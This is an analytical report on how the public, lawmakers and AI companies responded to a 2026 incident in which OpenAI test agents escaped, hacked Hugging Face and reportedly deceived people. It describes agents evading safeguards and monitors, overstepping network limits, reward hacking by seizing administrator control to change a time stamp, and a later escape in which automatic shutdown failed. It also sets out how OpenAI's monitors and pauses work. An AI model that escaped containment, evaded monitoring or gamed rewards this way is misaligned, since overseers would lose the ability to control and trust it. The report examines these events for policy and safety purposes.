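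### Testing the story on focus groups

The public may not have heard any of this. The most detailed evidence about how ordinary people reacted to the intrusion comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part. Engagious ran one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, both with conservative and liberal men and women. The firm does not say how many people took part or who paid for the tests.

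The main script argued for regulating AI. It began with familiar complaints about jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to possible catastrophes. It ended with six policies: government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, state laws if Congress did nothing, and more local say over data centres. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI's benefits, but participants doubted many of its promises.

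In July the script cited warnings from Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to make catastrophe seem plausible. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped, hacked other companies and deceived people. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and several compared the story to films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both liberals and conservatives.

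Engagious had also made other changes between the rounds, so the effect of the Hugging Face story is uncertain. In the August script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people stupid, with a more popular one, that AI is dehumanising. The tests also did not include a version in which the agents had merely made a mistake, or one in which OpenAI's managers were the main culprits, so they cannot show which account persuades people most.

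More important for regulation, participants in the July round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The story of the escaped model may have made people more afraid without much changing which laws they wanted, because they already had other reasons to want them.

### Polls before and after 21 July

A good test of whether the intrusion changed public opinion needs the same question asked shortly before and after OpenAI's announcement. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest, because it repeats a question the university asked in March. Three other surveys are less well timed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers three years apart. The interviews for Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* began before the announcement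 and ended after it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on two rounds of interviews with mostly the same people, but the second round ended two days before the announcement. It still helps show how opinion was moving beforehand.

| Survey | View | Earlier | Later | Was the later survey after 21 July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
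| YouGov | Concerned that AI could end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | Yes |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI could end humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | Yes |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (July 2026) | Partly |
| Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | No |
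| Annenberg | Opposed to new data centres nearby | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | No |

Public opinion of AI was worsening well before the intrusion. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the 55% Quinnipiac found in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025. The figure did not rise further by September. Opposition to data centres grew by 12 points in about four months, but the intrusion can explain little of that, because Hugging Face disclosed it only three days before Annenberg's interviews ended. The small rise in demand for regulation was not statistically significant.

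Quinnipiac's question could have missed some of the effect, though, because it was about daily life. Someone could become more afraid of losing control of AI without expecting more trouble from it at work or at home. YouGov's question about the end of humanity is more relevant, but a lot else happened between 2023 and 2026. The split between liberals and conservatives also suggests that party politics played a part. Rutgers found that since late 2024 confidence in AI had fallen among Democrats and risen among Republicans by similar amounts, while overall confidence hardly changed.

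Americans expressed a great deal of fear about AI in several September polls. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on interviews from 18 to 21 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

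That last result is weak evidence that fear had more than doubled since around the start of June, when 27% of voters in a poll reported by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, thought human extinction from AI was likely. The two figures are hard to compare because "likely" is a much stronger word than "moderate chance".

Also in September, a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together, with support from Altman and Musk. When YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, it referred to that week's warnings about AI. Any rise in concern that month could be due more to those warnings than to the intrusion two months earlier. The intrusion may have contributed indirectly by changing what industry leaders said. Alexander quotes a report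 that Altman called the intrusion the first security incident he had felt "viscerally".

No published poll seems to have asked people whether they had heard of the intrusion or whom they blamed for it. The closest question came from a Quinnipiac poll, in which 52% said they worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% said they worried more about autonomous agents. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers suggest that most Americans had not accepted a story that mainly blames the AI itself, though someone who worried more about human misuse could still believe that OpenAI's agents had schemed.

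Despite distrust of AI companies, only 26% of respondents in the Politico poll thought that industry leaders were warning of extinction as a publicity stunt. The question was about warnings in general, so it does not test Klonick's narrower charge about how OpenAI described one incident.

People also had more familiar worries than control of AI. In October, about eight in ten adults told pollsters it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters had named AI as one of their two most important issues.

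The Rutgers survey reached 5,154 adults over four weeks, so researchers could compare the interviews from before and after 21 July. They would have to check that the two groups were otherwise similar. Until someone does this, the evidence better supports a trend already under way than a sudden change caused by the intrusion. The intrusion probably had more influence on people who followed AI closely, including those who write laws about it.

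## What did lawmakers do after the intrusion, and did the framing matter?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. Members had introduced two relevant bills, sent OpenAI several letters and held hearings. The better-known bill would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Its sponsors presented it as an answer to the intrusion, but they had a draft before the intrusion became public.

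### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, on 23 July, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) came before the U.S. House of Representatives. Its sponsors were Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The bill would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Academic and other non-commercial projects would be exempt.

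These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system running and to cut off its users. They would also have to tell the Department of Homeland Security about a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
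- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

If the homeland security secretary decided such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the secretary did not reply within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill gives victims no right to sue.

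The text fits the scheming reading best but doesn't depend on it. Its references to sabotage and concealment match that reading closely, but an unintended goal could equally be a sign of reward hacking, and the clause on deaths and damage applies whatever the cause.

The sponsors' publicity used stronger language. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Lieu's office, says that OpenAI's model "went rogue", and Lieu warns that powerful systems can resist human intervention. Moran spoke more mildly of "stewardship". The bill's supporters did not all frame the problem the same way either. ControlAI, which campaigns against human extinction from AI, called the bill a step in the right direction, while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a way to stop any system that malfunctions, does serious harm or escapes control.

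On 30 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it. It may then have a better chance, because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu to their fourth most senior post there.

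### A draft from before the news

The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July 2026 on every page. Hugging Face locked the agents out that day, three days before it told the public and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so the intrusion cannot have inspired the draft. Judging by Broadband Breakfast's description, the bill Lieu introduced ten days later had the same main thresholds, deadline and penalties.

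An earlier episode is more likely to have influenced lawmakers. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. The department lifted the controls later that month (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu's office cites this episode alongside the intrusion and complains that the department had to use an export law "awkwardly".

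The bill's wording also fits the intrusion badly. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Most of the agents also ran on an unreleased model, and the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others. A government lawyer could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, happens in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no duty to report.

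A shutdown order would also have come too late, because OpenAI did not connect its test with Hugging Face until a week after the agents had been locked out.

A reporting duty might have done more if it had clearly covered tests and training. A report on the alarm of 27 June would have been due by 12 July, one day after agents got into Hugging Face. A report on the forbidden internet access that a team at OpenAI noticed around 26 May would have been due about a month before the break-in. Officials would still have had to see that this access was important, which OpenAI's own leaders had failed to do.

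### A second bill, built around audits

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It grew out of a draft they had published in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft included provisions for independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In June, Moran had also proposed a federal system for reporting incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Much of what people recommended after the intrusion had therefore already been proposed.

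The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the FRONTIER Act's duties, which increase with a developer's size. Large developers would publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The very largest would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess their safeguards continuously. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act expressly applies to models that a company uses only internally. Developers would have to report a loss of control. They would also have to report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

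The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, but the AI Kill Switch Act gives a similar power to a different department, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both.

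The FRONTIER Act suits all three readings of the intrusion. Its clause on deception addresses scheming, its audits address negligence, and its reports would be useful after an error. Rep. Obernolte argued for it in plainer terms than Lieu did, calling in his office's announcement for regulation to keep pace with AI without undermining innovation.

The main obstacle to the bill may be a dispute over whether it should override state laws, which has little to do with how people interpret the intrusion. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including audits and incident reports. Lieu has said he would reject federal rules that prevent states from setting stricter ones. On 19 November Trahan published a plan to keep any state law that protects people better, but no revised bill text had appeared by the end of the month. A similar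 dispute delayed the American oil spill bill until one side gave way.

### What lawmakers asked OpenAI

The first congressional letters focused on OpenAI. On 31 July Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, requested a briefing. Their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) reflected the negligence reading: they asked how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, and why it had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened. They also raised Hugging Face's complaint that safeguards on commercial models can get in the way of defenders.

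Twenty-nine House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August. The letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) mentions "potential negligence". The Democrats asked when OpenAI could have stopped the agents, whether anybody had warned it and whether it had followed its own safety policy. They also asked about scheming, including whether the agents had reasoned about avoiding detection or shutdown and whether any had left instructions for later models to find. They called for hearings but could not arrange them themselves because Republicans controlled the House. OpenAI pointed them to its published reports and the outside investigation, and Casar wrote again.

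The tone changed in September, after OpenAI's full report and the discovery of agents' messages on a German website. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, described a "sprawling and significant campaign" by the agents to evade safeguards and monitoring (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). He wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. That is more sinister than the case Greenblatt and colleagues reported, in which an agent agreed to end its run early for an experiment. But Blumenthal also accused OpenAI of limiting the outside investigation, and he wanted compulsory independent audits, which he had already proposed in his own bill.

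The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue" but called OpenAI's own conduct "reckless", because the company had not acted more drastically when its staff learned what the agents were doing. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models.

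Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Hawley's proposed rule for AI companies: "if you break it, you pay for it". The hearing's title suggests that the AI was scheming, but the rule is ordinary liability and would apply equally to a company whose AI had made a mistake.

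At an earlier Senate hearing, the intrusion had served mainly as evidence of what AI can do. In late July Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, cited it in arguing for a strong federal system for testing AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. She mentioned it alongside the danger that AI could help design biological weapons, a risk of misuse rather than misbehaviour.

A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology went to court instead of waiting for Congress. On 29 September it sued OpenAI under California's law on computer access. It asked for an order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems, but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

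### Is a shutdown power the wrong remedy?

Six days after the bill's introduction, Klonick wrote that a kill switch solves the problem of an overly powerful machine, which is how OpenAI had presented the intrusion. She thinks the real problem was that the company had turned off its safeguards and set up its containment badly, exposing an outsider to harm with no external oversight, no duty to disclose anything beforehand and no clear liability. She would require incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, and security standards for internal tests, and would make companies liable for harm to third parties.

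People who disagree about AI can all support her list, because it requires them to believe only that AI companies are ordinary firms that sometimes cut corners. Klonick also worries that a poor law would be hard to replace. She cites the rules behind website cookie notices, which have survived although people know they do little good.

Her criticism is strongest on internal tests. She points out that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover them, and the AI Kill Switch Act does exclude them. She is less fair to the rest of the bill, which requires incident reports, the first item on her own list.

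Lieu's best reply came in August, in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026). He accepts that the model "was not being malicious" and was only trying to finish its assigned task, but says this should frighten people more. He compares an agent to a son whom he sends for milk with too little money. The son comes home without milk, but an agent might rob a bank. Governments can already order recalls of contaminated food and defective cars without proving intent to harm. On this argument, a shutdown power is useful whether a machine is scheming, is faulty or has a careless owner.

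Lieu also answers the objection that the government can already do this through export controls. He argues that the June order was blunt and improvised, with no defined level of risk and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Klonick herself cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that such controls already work as a kill switch but lack due process. That is a reason to replace the controls with a law that has definitions, graduated steps and appeals.

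Both can be right, because lawmakers can adopt both shutdown powers and rules for internal tests. Lieu shows that a shutdown power is worth having, but not that it would have helped in July. The power could also be abused. Stan (2026) points out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The FRONTIER Act protects somewhat better against abuse, since its orders expire and the government has to justify them.

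Clément Delangue, the head of the company that the agents attacked, was also ambivalent. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would not provide public reporting anyway, because the non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. His position is close to Klonick's, though his company distributes open models and so also has a business reason to be cautious about shutdown powers.

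### Later proposals

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would not need a licence. The FRONTIER Act is stricter on both points, and safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft also focuses more on the danger from a very powerful model than on carelessness in a company's tests.

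In September the United States also announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Like the emergency centre that followed the Morris worm, such a channel makes sense whether a machine has schemed or malfunctioned.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His wording suggests fear of a machine that acts against people, but the agreement he proposed also includes independent checks and the disclosure of incidents (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham has not introduced a British AI bill.

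### Did the remedies follow the readings?

Stone's argument implied that treating the intrusion as scheming would lead to shutdown powers, treating it as an error would lead to technical standards, and treating it as negligence would lead to damages and fines.

| Response | Reading its wording assumes | Main remedy | Does the remedy fit the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mostly scheming | Shutdown orders | Yes, but the draft came before the news |
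| FRONTIER Act | All three | Audits, reports and emergency orders | Too broad to tell |
| Ogles and Ramirez's letter | Negligence | A briefing on the security of tests | Yes |
| Casar's letter | Negligence, with questions about scheming | Publication of logs, hearings, federal safeguards | Partly |
| Cantwell at the hearing | None clearly; she stressed what AI can do | Federal testing | Too vague to tell |
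| Blumenthal's letter | Scheming and negligence | Compulsory independent audits | Better for negligence |
| Hawley's letter and hearing | Scheming and negligence | Liability for damage | Only for negligence |

The lawmakers' framing matched their proposals only loosely. Blumenthal and Hawley used some of the most alarming language about rogue agents, yet they asked for audits and liability, which are close to what Klonick recommends. This is evidence against her claim that the existential framing systematically leads to the wrong rules. It also weakens Nguyen and colleagues' concern that talk of "rogue" agents gives companies a defence, since neither senator excused OpenAI. But letters and speeches commit a senator to little, and one who calls for liability at a hearing has not yet had to settle who would pay, for what and how much.

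The AI Kill Switch Act is a fairly clear case of the remedy coming before the framing. Lieu already wanted a shutdown power when he used the intrusion to argue for it. In July he warned of machines that resist human intervention, and in August he said the model had no malice, but he wanted the same law both times. That consistency alone does not show his reasoning, since it fits both someone who starts from a remedy and someone who sincerely thinks a shutdown power is needed whatever the cause.

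The exclusion for testing is more telling, because it may exempt the July event that the sponsors were citing. If they had reasoned from that event, they would have had a strong reason to remove the exclusion. They left it in when they introduced the bill, and it was still there four months later. They had only two days to make changes in July after OpenAI's announcement, but they could have published a new version since.

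Lieu's next bill could be better evidence of whether the intrusion influenced him. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting one on testing, audits and disclosure. If it covers the unreleased models and internal tests that his first bill excluded, he probably learned from the intrusion. If it excludes them again, the facts of the intrusion will have had little effect on what he proposes.

### What else was pushing Congress to act

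Washington was already moving towards regulation before July. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a "regulatory spring" that began after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, and notes that President Trump had just signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. Bracy was reporting on a conference panel about which shock might lead to new rules. The panel discussed cyberattacks that use AI, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure, but not the possibility of an AI company losing control of its own test. One speaker said that the biggest event is not always the one that leads to regulation, because timing, media reaction and the way shocks combine also matter.

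The public also already supported being able to shut AI systems down. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters wanted AI companies to have that ability. The institute is an advocacy group, and the way such a group words its questions can raise the figure, but Engagious also found support for a kill switch among people who were not worried about catastrophe.

The resignations and warnings of September make it hard to tell what prompted lawmakers' later responses. Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly. Two days later Hawley opened his investigation with a letter that cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. That week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development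 until a regulator had set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) attributed lawmakers' response to Coxon as well as to the intrusion. But his resignation cannot explain the letters of July and August, which came before it, and Hawley also gave OpenAI's own report as a reason for his inquiry.

Further incidents kept lawmakers' attention on the subject. By 6 August Lieu was arguing that continuing hacks by AI agents made his bill more urgent (Rep. Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Casar's letter four days later cited new cases from the UK's AI Security Institute and from one of OpenAI's outside testers. Each new case made it harder to dismiss the first incident as a freak event, as the second Boeing crash had done with the first crash.

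The intrusion most clearly affected what lawmakers paid attention to. Lieu used it to promote his bill, members of both parties questioned OpenAI, and Hawley made it the subject of a hearing. There is much less evidence that any interpretation of the intrusion changed the text of a bill. The lack of a new law by December doesn't show that the intrusion had no effect on Congress. Even after the Exxon Valdez spill, the Oil Pollution Act took nearly 17 months to become law.

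## What did AI companies and alignment researchers change?

OpenAI changed its practices faster than Congress changed the law. Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion came to light in July 2026, the company stopped its most advanced models from running code on its research computers, then decided case by case which work could resume. By late August it had published a plan covering security, monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and incident response.

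### OpenAI's plan, part by part

The security measures mostly respond to the view that the incident was caused by negligence, because they concern how OpenAI built its laboratory. In July, agents escaped through a single service that many of them shared. OpenAI's technical report describes a design in which risky code must run in a sealed virtual computer. One set of network barriers surrounds that computer and a separate set surrounds the whole cluster, so that no single failure lets an agent out. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing shared services, and building tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly.

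Monitoring is the response that best fits a reading of the incident as scheming. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are slower and use more computing power, to examine the model's actions and chain of thought. Because the detectors don't depend on what the model writes, they might pick up something it left out. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models being watched.

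The alignment measures mainly respond to the view that the incident was an error, because they change what training rewards. OpenAI found a case in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a web page that offered no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of its computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. It's also training them to distrust instructions from other agents and to keep to their original permissions during long tasks. A smaller part of the work addresses scheming, including honesty training and audits that look for kinds of misalignment nobody has thought to test for.

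The new rules on incident response address the negligence reading most directly. On 27 June the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also specifying which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A company that fully accepted the negligence reading might also compensate the victim and discipline staff, but neither is among the plan's four parts.

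### Two pauses with different causes

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited the intrusion and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have "critical" hacking ability under the company's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had already reported the concern about Astra on 7 August, along with OpenAI's statement that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The two reasons overlap slightly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, noticed that OpenAI's later report linked a different model from the Astra family to the July attack on the company's own network.

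The September pause followed a new incident on 20 September, when a research model that should have been offline found a gap in the network barriers and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. OpenAI suspended training, testing and any use of its most capable models with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said it had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

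News reports gave different causes for the September pause. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked it to agents' activity on government websites, which came to light around the same time. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape on 20 September.

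A pause is better evidence of how a company interprets an incident than tighter barriers are. The August pause is ambiguous, however, because the concern about Astra might have justified it without the intrusion. The September pause is clearer evidence. The model had exploited a configuration error, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Engineers can usually correct such an error quickly, but OpenAI stopped work on all its most capable models. It also decided to abandon the training run of the model involved and start a new one with better alignment, which suggests that it saw the model's behaviour as part of the problem. Outside pressure may have contributed too, because the Senate was about to hold its hearing on "Rogue AI".

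Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that the length of a delay matters less than whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. By that measure, OpenAI did not take enough time in August, because a model got past its barriers again a month later.

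### Which measures are in place?

OpenAI's technical report lists its reforms under the heading "Changes made", but much of the text describes unfinished work. For example, the company "is developing" tools to halt tests and a framework for deciding which warnings staff must pass on. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning in July. But it had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting that kind of behaviour, so they would probably do less well against something unfamiliar.

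The escape on 20 September tested the monitoring and shutdown systems. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Detection therefore worked better than OpenAI had promised, but stopping the model worked much worse. The response was still much faster than in the summer, when OpenAI took 22 days after the alarm of 27 June to stop the hacking tests.

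| Measure | When OpenAI announced it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A technical report and an outside review | July | Both appeared on 26 August |
| Alerts within 30 minutes | 18 August | Worked in 15 minutes on 20 September |
| A pause if staff cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes | 18 August | Missed on 20 September |
| A tool for finding and halting tests | 26 August | OpenAI introduced one, called Control Room, on 9 November |
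| Safety cases for training | 28 September | OpenAI says it has introduced them |
| No live internet access in the most advanced training | 23 October | OpenAI's own statement |
| Voluntary standards with other AI companies | Undated | A promise |

OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes Control Room as a way to track and stop AI workloads. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This should address the September failure, but only another emergency or an unannounced drill with outsiders present would show whether it does.

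Safety cases are the most ambitious item in the table. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending the idea to training, which makes sense because both of the year's escapes at OpenAI happened before release. It said companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they probably could not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new generation of models can behave in unexpected ways. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff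 use and another before its release.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. If OpenAI had needed one to restart testing on 7 July, somebody would have had to explain how agents had taken over the package service, and that person might have learned about the message board. But a company that writes and approves its own safety case can still overlook the same facts. OpenAI separately promised to build voluntary standards with other companies and backed a California bill on the independent assessment of AI safety. The bill could help if outsiders review safety cases.

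### Anthropic's different response

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report in August and argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. In February it had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them. This reversed the two companies' usual roles, since Anthropic has generally been more openly cautious than OpenAI.

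Anthropic's interpretation of its own incidents may have shaped its response. In August it blamed them mainly on an operational failure, which is no obvious reason to stop training. In September it blamed misalignment instead, and Amodei called for a joint slowdown. But Jacob Coxon's resignation that month could explain Amodei's call just as well.

Anthropic most clearly changed how it investigates incidents. For example, it runs tests that recreate past incidents and agreed to give METR broader access. Checking network connections before a test and monitoring the test as it runs would do more to prevent a repeat, but outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic now does both consistently without seeing its test records.

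Staff at Google and Meta signed a public letter, the most visible collective response. Their signatures do not commit either company to changing how it tests models.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the intrusion, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to do so yet.

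The letter's argument is about competition. AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society might then need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has a reliable way to make everyone slow down together. Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, suggested starting with more openness about how American companies train models and use them internally, then building ways for countries to verify each other's promises.

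A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early count quoted by Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, shows how far support varied:

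| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because they rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The letter does not mention the intrusion, and its main concern, the automation of AI research, is a different problem. Anthropic's endorsement cited the company's own June research on AI systems that improve themselves. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Agreeing on a text across several rival companies and collecting over a thousand signatures would probably have taken more than a week, so the idea is likely to be older than OpenAI's announcement. The intrusion did affect how some people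 saw the letter. An OpenAI employee who signed wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than expected, and Mowshowitz thought the attack made preparation much more urgent. The intrusion probably drew attention to both the letter and the AI Kill Switch Act, though it had not inspired either.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, criticised the letter's vagueness. The phrase "emerging risks" could mean agents that break out of tests today or future machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was deliberate and sensible, because it let people with different fears sign. Someone could support the letter under either the scheming or the error reading. The letter fits the negligence reading less well, because it blames competition for the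 danger, so a company can sign without admitting carelessness.

### What each reading implies for research

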